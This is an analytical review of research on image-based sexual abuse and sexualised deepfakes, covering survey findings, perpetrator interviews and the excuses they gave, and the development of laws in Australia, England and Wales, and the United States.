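People can only report abuse they have found out about, so surveys undercount victims. Very few victims in 2016 said their images had appeared on "revenge porn" websites, while most mentioned phones, email and social media, where a friend is likely to see the picture and tell them. Powell and colleagues cite research suggesting that closed online groups mainly trade pictures of women and girls. If so, surveys miss more female victims than male ones.

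In 2016, high distress was almost twice as common among victims as among other people. It affected 80% of those who had received threats, 75% of those whose images someone had distributed and 67% of those whose images someone had taken. Henry and colleagues measured distress with the Kessler scale, ten questions about how often a person has felt tired, depressed or anxious in the past 30 days. This weakens the evidence, because the abuse could have happened at any time since the person was 16.

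The researchers presented these results as proof of serious harm. Some of the distress probably comes from the abuse, but a single survey cannot show how much. People who were already depressed may be easier to target, and someone with a violent partner may be distressed mainly by the violence. The answers about fear are better evidence of harm because respondents were describing how they felt about the abuse itself.

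### Altered images before and after deepfakes

Flynn has led the team's work on altered images, but the 2016 survey had already touched on them. In it, 25% of men and 14% of women said they had discovered an image that someone had drawn, altered or manipulated to show them in a sexual way. Most of these cases must have involved simpler editing, because sexualised deepfakes first attracted public attention a year later, when a Reddit user posted videos with the faces of famous women on the bodies of pornography performers.

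In *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2022) used the three-country survey and other methods to study altered images. More than 14% of respondents had been victims of this kind of abuse, and about 8% admitted to committing it. Men were more likely than women to have been victims and to have been perpetrators. Both were also more common among younger people, lesbian, gay and bisexual people, and people who needed help with movement or communication. Victims and perpetrators often reported several kinds of abuse.

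The 14% figure covers digital alteration in general, not just AI-made images, and a respondent may not know which software someone used.

The result for men and a count of deepfakes found online seem to conflict, but they could both be right because they measure different things. *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025) cites the count, by the detection company Sensity, in which 96% of the deepfakes were sexual and most of those showed women. Sensity counted files, and one actress can appear in thousands of them, whereas Flynn and her colleagues counted people who knew that someone had altered an image of them, including images that never left a group chat.

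The 2022 study found motives besides revenge, which Flynn and her colleagues later listed as harm, control and humour. They also noted that partners and ex-partners were more prominent among the perpetrators in that study than in the later interviews.

### Interviews with people who made sexualised deepfakes

For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025), three researchers interviewed ten perpetrators and fifteen victims in June 2024. Eight of the perpetrators were men, and eleven of the victims were women. A recruitment company invited participants from its database, and the interviews took place over Zoom with the cameras off. All ten perpetrators had both made and shared deepfakes, and seven had also used real images to abuse people.

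Flynn and her colleagues identified four motives: money, curiosity, causing harm and approval from peers. Revenge, which falls under causing harm, appeared only where a relationship had ended or someone had turned down a romantic advance.

Eugene, for example, made fake profiles of his ex-boyfriend on three dating apps and let people who contacted him see altered nude pictures. Eugene said the man had cheated on him and "he deserved this". Jesse sent altered images of a former partner, who was also his employee, to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to one that included her adult daughter. Both cases resemble the popular idea of "revenge porn", except that the pictures were fake. Stella, whose ex-partner had done something similar to her, thought it was about control and described it as part of his wider abuse.

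In other cases, people made images of their friends for reasons unrelated to revenge. Luca made pictures and videos of male friends performing sexual acts with other men, to embarrass them at bucks' parties, and had some of the images printed on T-shirts. Idris made images of a friend whom others were teasing for "acting a bit gay". Cases like these may help explain why so many men in the surveys report altered images.

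Louis had shared real pictures of women to show his friends whom he had slept with, and called the pictures a trophy. He said that with deepfakes, his friends admired his skill instead. Some of the older perpetrators mentioned the technology's novelty, and several were surprised by how easy it was. Flynn and her colleagues noted that curiosity was rarely the only motive. It may explain why someone makes a picture, but it is a weaker explanation for why he sends it to others.

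Only victims mentioned money, and four described sextortion by someone they had met online. Zainab had a friendly video call with a woman she met on Facebook, then received sexualised deepfakes of herself with a demand for payment. She had not sent any sexual pictures in that exchange, so the usual advice not to share nudes would not have protected her.

In Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*, Flynn said that some young men encourage each other to make these images as a way to bond or gain status. The interviews support the point about status but not especially the point about youth, since the perpetrators were 37 on average and the oldest was 53. The release also says that women were targeted more for harm, control or sexualisation, and men more for money or humour. This pattern comes from 25 interviews, so it is a reasonable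 idea to test in a survey. The article warns against treating the sample as evidence about gender, or concluding from its few partner cases that partners seldom commit this abuse.

### How perpetrators excused themselves

Flynn and her colleagues compared the perpetrators' explanations with "techniques of neutralisation", a list of excuses that the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza published in 1957. People use these excuses when they know others consider an act wrong but want to keep thinking well of themselves.

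The most common excuse was that nobody had been hurt. Malik accepted that such images could be compromising for some people, but thought his own were "quite funny". Idris distinguished malicious images from ones that were clearly jokes. Jesse admitted wanting to hurt his former partner, but also called the images "art".

One perpetrator, Deon, blamed the victim. He belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures of another member's ex-girlfriend, taken from her account on the subscription site OnlyFans. A few objected, but the rest decided that she was "fair game" because she had put the pictures online herself. Other perpetrators blamed the tools for making such images so easy to create.

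These attitudes extend beyond people who make deepfakes. In the 2016 survey, 66% of people who admitted to image-based sexual abuse agreed to some extent with statements that blamed victims, excused perpetrators or played down the harm, compared with 35% of everyone else. Some victims also played down the abuse. Emilia called what happened to her "a very stupid joke that went too far", and others compared themselves with people who had suffered physical violence. Flynn and her colleagues thought this might be a way of coping.

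Perpetrators also had little reason to reconsider their actions. None of the ten had faced legal consequences. Three victims had tried to report the abuse, but the police took no action. They told one victim to change her phone number and another to delete the photo.

### An experiment on blame and harm

Eaton, Flynn, Powell and Scott then tested how the public judges these cases, in a study published online in December 2025 and in a 2026 volume of *Computers in Human Behavior*. They showed 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia a digitally generated nude image of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. Each participant saw only one version, then rated how much they blamed the victim and the perpetrator and how much harm they thought the victim had suffered.

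Participants thought women suffered more harm than men, both when someone made a deepfake of them and when someone shared it. Male participants saw less harm than female participants did and held perpetrators less responsible. Americans blamed victims more than British and Australian participants did. Participants also thought that making a deepfake harmed the Black woman less than the white or East Asian woman.

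The experiment measures opinions, so it can't show who is harmed more. The participants' views on gender match what victims reported in the surveys, but those views may still make it harder for a man like Lincoln, one of the interviewed victims, to get help. He refused to pay the people who had made a fake nude of him, and they sent it to his friend.

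## How far the framing reached research, law and policy

Lawmakers have adopted much of the broader scope set out in this work, but few use the name "image-based sexual abuse". Under that scope, creating, sharing and threatening to share sexual images all count as abuse, whether or not the perpetrator wanted revenge or meant to cause distress.

### What people call it now

Researchers quickly took up the term "image-based sexual abuse". By 2023 it had its own encyclopedia article, and researchers in Ireland and Britain outside the original project were using or adapting it. It has not fully replaced the older term, which several studies in the review of victim-blaming research still used.

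Campaigners often leave "sexual" out of the term. In October 2026 the British group #NotYourPorn, the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day submitted a formal complaint about how police investigate "image-based abuse", the term they use throughout #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint*.

Australian officials chose other terms for image-based sexual abuse. In 2016 the Senate committee recommended the phrase "non-consensual sharing of intimate images". The same phrase appears in the title of the principles that Australian governments published in 2017 and in the title of a 2018 federal act. The eSafety Commissioner uses "image-based abuse".

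Legislators have mostly used "intimate image" in statutes, although South Australia's used "invasive image". Henry and colleagues objected to "invasive" because a picture made in a loving relationship is not invasive until someone shares it. "Intimate image" avoids that problem but still describes the picture rather than what the perpetrator did. Some term like it is hard to avoid because a criminal law has to specify which images it covers.

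Officials have adopted the word "abuse" more readily than "sexual". The Australian Capital Territory called its 2017 law the Crimes (Intimate Image Abuse) Amendment Act. British ministers used "intimate image abuse" as a heading in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), as did officials in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on a new criminal justice law. The older term "revenge porn" still appears in the factsheet, which suggests the Revenge Porn Helpline as a possible official registry of these images.

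"Image-based abuse" now has two official meanings. The eSafety Commissioner uses it for roughly the acts that Flynn's team studied. The British Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026), published on 2 December, defines "online image-based abuse" to include images that are not intimate. One of its examples is an ordinary photograph of a woman that someone reposts with degrading comments.

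### Australian law from 2013 to 2026

South Australia legislated first, in 2013. Victoria followed in 2014, making it an offence to distribute an intimate image or threaten to distribute one. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the perpetrator meant to cause distress or that the victim suffered any. Victoria had outlawed upskirting in 2007.

According to Parliament of Australia's *Legislative responses*, the Senate committee heard evidence that the Victorian law did not deal with doctored images, and that "distribute" might not include showing someone a picture on a phone.

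Federal prosecutors had only a general offence of using a phone or internet service to "menace, harass or cause offence". Two Labor MPs proposed specific offences in October 2015, but their bill lapsed in April 2016. In February 2016 the Senate committee recommended federal offences for recording an intimate image without consent, sharing one, and threatening to do either, even if the image did not exist. It also recommended giving an agency the power to order websites to remove images.

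State laws would still matter, because the federal parliament's power in this area comes from its control of postal and telecommunications services. A federal offence might therefore not cover a man who leaves a printed photograph on someone's doorstep.

The 2017 national principles advised against requiring proof of harm or of intent to cause it. That August, new laws took effect in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, and both covered altered images. The New South Wales law has separate offences for recording, distributing and threatening, each with a maximum of three years in prison, and courts can order an offender to delete the images. Henry and colleagues describe the case of the nurse who photographed an anaesthetised patient as one of the catalysts for the law.

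In 2018 the federal parliament added a civil penalty scheme, which the eSafety Commissioner enforces. The Commissioner can order the removal of an intimate image and ask a court to impose a financial penalty on someone who posted it without consent or threatened to. The scheme covers altered images. It also covers pictures of a person without religious clothing that they always wear in public. Most of the professionals in the 2019 report had wanted to leave such pictures out of the criminal law.

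In 2024 Australia's federal parliament made it a crime to send a sexualised deepfake without consent. Judith Bailie, a researcher for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares the law with those of other countries in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026). The maximum penalty is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made or altered the deepfake. Making one and keeping it is not an offence under this law, but Victoria, New South Wales and South Australia have made creation a crime.

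### What professionals and the public wanted

These laws are close to what the 52 professionals and advocates in the 2019 report asked for. Henry and colleagues spoke to them in 44 interviews across New South Wales, South Australia and Victoria. All of them thought prosecutors should not have to prove that the victim suffered harm. Some pointed out that a victim may not know anyone has shared her picture. Donna, a victim support advocate, thought people who manage distress well should not get less protection.

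Most interviewees also opposed requiring proof that the perpetrator intended harm. Jacqui, who did the same work as Donna, said men often share pictures to brag to their friends, without thinking about the victim. Police and legal experts were more likely to disagree. Dean, a legal expert, argued that "all crime has to be deliberate". But a law can require that a man shared a picture deliberately without requiring that he wanted to upset the woman in it. Jackson, an academic, suggested that intent to harm could make an offence more serious without being required for a conviction.

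All but three wanted the law to cover altered images. Two of the three thought such images did less harm. The third, Peter, accepted that the problem was serious but thought defamation law might deal with it better.

They disagreed more about what should count as distribution. Most wanted it to include showing a picture to one person. Michael, a legal expert, would have required at least two viewers, and Olivia, who represented the industry, wanted to limit it to sharing on a mass scale. Mia, a victim support advocate, doubted that police could prove a case in which someone showed a picture on a phone. Bianca, another legal expert, would have included showing anyway, because teachers and campaigners could then tell people it was illegal.

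Many of these people worked with victims or had campaigned for new laws, so their near-agreement does not show what Australians in general thought. The 2016 survey is better evidence of that. In it, 81% of respondents (84% of women and 77% of men) agreed that sharing a nude or sexual image without the person's permission should be a crime. Even among people who admitted to image-based sexual abuse, 77% agreed. The statement covered only sharing, so the result does not show support for offences of taking images or making threats. It also did not cover what prosecutors should have to prove.

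### England and Wales

England and Wales started with a much narrower law. From 2015 it was an offence to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without consent, but only if the perpetrator intended to cause the victim distress. A man who shared pictures of a woman to entertain his friends could avoid conviction if he hoped she would never find out. The offence did not cover taking pictures, threatening to share them or pasting someone's face onto a naked body. Parliament extended it to threats in 2021 but kept the intent requirement.

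The Online Safety Act 2023 removed the requirement to prove intent to cause distress. Since January 2024, the basic offence has been sharing an intimate image without consent and without a reasonable belief that the person consented. Intent to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or a purpose of sexual gratification, now makes the offence more serious, much as Jackson had suggested in Australia. Parliament also covered threats and altered images, and put the offences in the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which fits McGlynn and Rackley's view that the law should treat these acts as sexual offences.

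The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of another person without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Act became law in June 2025, but the offence took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Act including new intimate image-related offences*. The law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), attributes the government's eventual action to the controversy over Grok, the AI tool on the social network X that people had used to make sexualised pictures of others.

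The older voyeurism offences covered only some cases of taking a real intimate picture without consent, and often depended on the perpetrator's purpose. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence of taking or recording an intimate image without consent, with the same structure as the sharing offence. The basic version carries up to six months in prison, and the versions that require intent to distress or a sexual purpose carry up to two years.

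One exception allows photographing someone who is voluntarily undressed in a public place and has no reasonable expectation of privacy. It resembles a distinction McGlynn and Rackley drew in 2017 and covers their example of the streaker. Another exception, which applies only to the basic offence, allows photographs taken as part of medical care if the patient is under 16 and unable to consent. It would not protect someone like the New South Wales nurse, whose patient was an adult.

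The Act became law in April 2026, but the offence of taking intimate images still had no start date in July. Once that offence takes effect, the law in England and Wales will cover all three behaviours in the Australian definition. Parliament has also gone beyond that definition by banning the making and supply of "nudification" tools, which generate fake intimate images. In October, the Home Office issued guidance for police on these offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

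### The United States

The American Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including an AI-made one. Bailie gives the maximum sentence as two years where the victim is an adult. The Act does not go as far as the British and Australian laws. It does not make creating an image a crime, and when someone publishes a picture of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publication caused harm or that the person intended it to.

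### Enforcement

Removing the intent requirement makes a case easier to prove, but police still have to investigate it. Between January 2015 and July 2017, Victorian police recorded 415 cases of distributing an intimate image and made 62 arrests, and recorded 144 threats and made 52 arrests. Henry and colleagues thought these numbers were low compared with the one in five survey respondents who had been victims. The comparison is loose because the survey asked about any abuse since the age of 16 and included taking pictures, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

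One of their interviewees had heard of authorities just telling victims to get a new phone number. After a decade of law reform, police gave similar advice to one of the deepfake victims Flynn and her colleagues interviewed in 2024.

The October 2026 complaint about British police draws on testimony from more than 100 victims and on police data from across England and Wales. In the same month, IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) described how anonymous accounts, difficulty getting platforms' data and national borders can hinder prosecutions over images made with Grok. These obstacles do not depend on how legislators define the offence.

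### Did the word "revenge" lead to narrow laws?

Henry and colleagues noted that prosecutors in New Zealand, the United Kingdom and parts of the United States had to prove intent to cause distress, and called this "arguably the outcome of problematic terminology". McGlynn and Rackley had made the same link in their 2015 evidence on the Scottish bill.

The laws they describe allow a rough test of whether the term "revenge porn" influenced legislation. It was the usual popular term in all these places between 2013 and 2016, so if it had a strong effect, most of the laws from those years should have been narrow.

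| Law | Did it cover threats? | Did prosecutors have to prove intent to cause distress or harm? |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2013 | Not until 2016 | No |
| Victoria, 2014 | Yes | No |
| Canada, 2014 | No | No |
| England and Wales, 2015 | No | Yes |
| New Zealand, 2015 | No | Yes, and that harm occurred |
| Scotland, 2016 | Yes | Yes, or recklessness |

Half of the laws did not require intent to cause distress or harm. Victoria's law also covered threats, a year before the term "image-based sexual abuse" first appeared in print. Legislators could evidently write a broad law while the public still described the problem as revenge.

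New Zealand is a poor example of the effect for a different reason. Its parliament wrote a general law against many kinds of harmful digital communication, not a "revenge porn" law. The intent requirement applied to all of them, so the word "revenge" can hardly explain it.

Legislators also wrote motives other than revenge into laws. The New South Wales filming offence that failed in the nurse's case required a sexual motive. In England, a 1988 law on malicious messages already required intent to cause distress or anxiety, so the people who drafted the 2015 offence may simply have followed a familiar model. The British minister who played down faked pictures was mistaken about harm, not about motive.

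A better name did not guarantee a better law. The Scottish committee rejected "revenge porn", but the resulting law kept the bill's requirement of intent or recklessness. In Australia, the Senate committee preferred a name that covers only sharing, but also recommended offences for recording and threats.

The popular term may still have made narrow laws easier to accept. England's 2015 offence closely fits the story of the vengeful ex, and a legislator with that story in mind might not have noticed what the offence left out. Showing that this happened would require evidence from the people who drafted the law or voted for it. The comparison between countries suggests that legal tradition and beliefs about harm mattered at least as much as the label.

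### Flynn's influence on the laws

Flynn's profile on Monash Lens, her university's news site, states that her research "informed the introduction of federal and state laws" in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but does not name any of them. It also lists advisory work for the eSafety Commissioner, the United Nations, Meta and the dating company Bumble. This work gives her access to policymakers but is not evidence that she changed a statute.

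The clearest official record of influence is the Senate committee's 2016 report, which cites Henry, Flynn and Powell in its discussion of the law. They had argued that a new offence should clearly cover showing an image as well as sending it, whether one person saw it or millions. The Australian Capital Territory's 2017 law closely matches their proposal. Its definition of distribution includes "show", and the offence applies even if nobody looks at the image. But others who gave evidence to the committee had raised the same problem, so the resemblance does not prove that the drafters got the idea from Flynn's team.

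The committee also cited the team on intent, but seems to have misunderstood their proposal, which was that a person should be guilty only if he knew, or had reason to know, that there was no consent. The Parliament of Australia chapter then reports that other witnesses disagreed, but most of them were objecting to a different requirement, that the person intended to cause harm. The committee eventually recommended that the offences apply to people who act "knowingly or recklessly", which is compatible with the team's proposal. Federal prosecutors had asked for recklessness to be included.

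Timing limits how much the team's later research could have influenced legislation. South Australia and Victoria legislated before the 2016 survey, and the full report on the survey and interviews came out in March 2019, after the 2017 laws and the federal civil scheme. Any influence on those laws must have come from earlier work, such as the team's submissions, its shorter 2017 report and the Melbourne roundtable, where government policy staff were in the audience. The team could have had more effect on the later laws on deepfakes.

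The claim about Britain is plausible, but the link is indirect. McGlynn and Rackley had been giving evidence to legislators since 2015, and Flynn worked with them on the joint project from 2017, before Parliament removed the intent requirement. The American claim is harder to support because many states had passed laws before the team ran its first dedicated survey, and Citron and Franks had argued for a federal offence in 2014.
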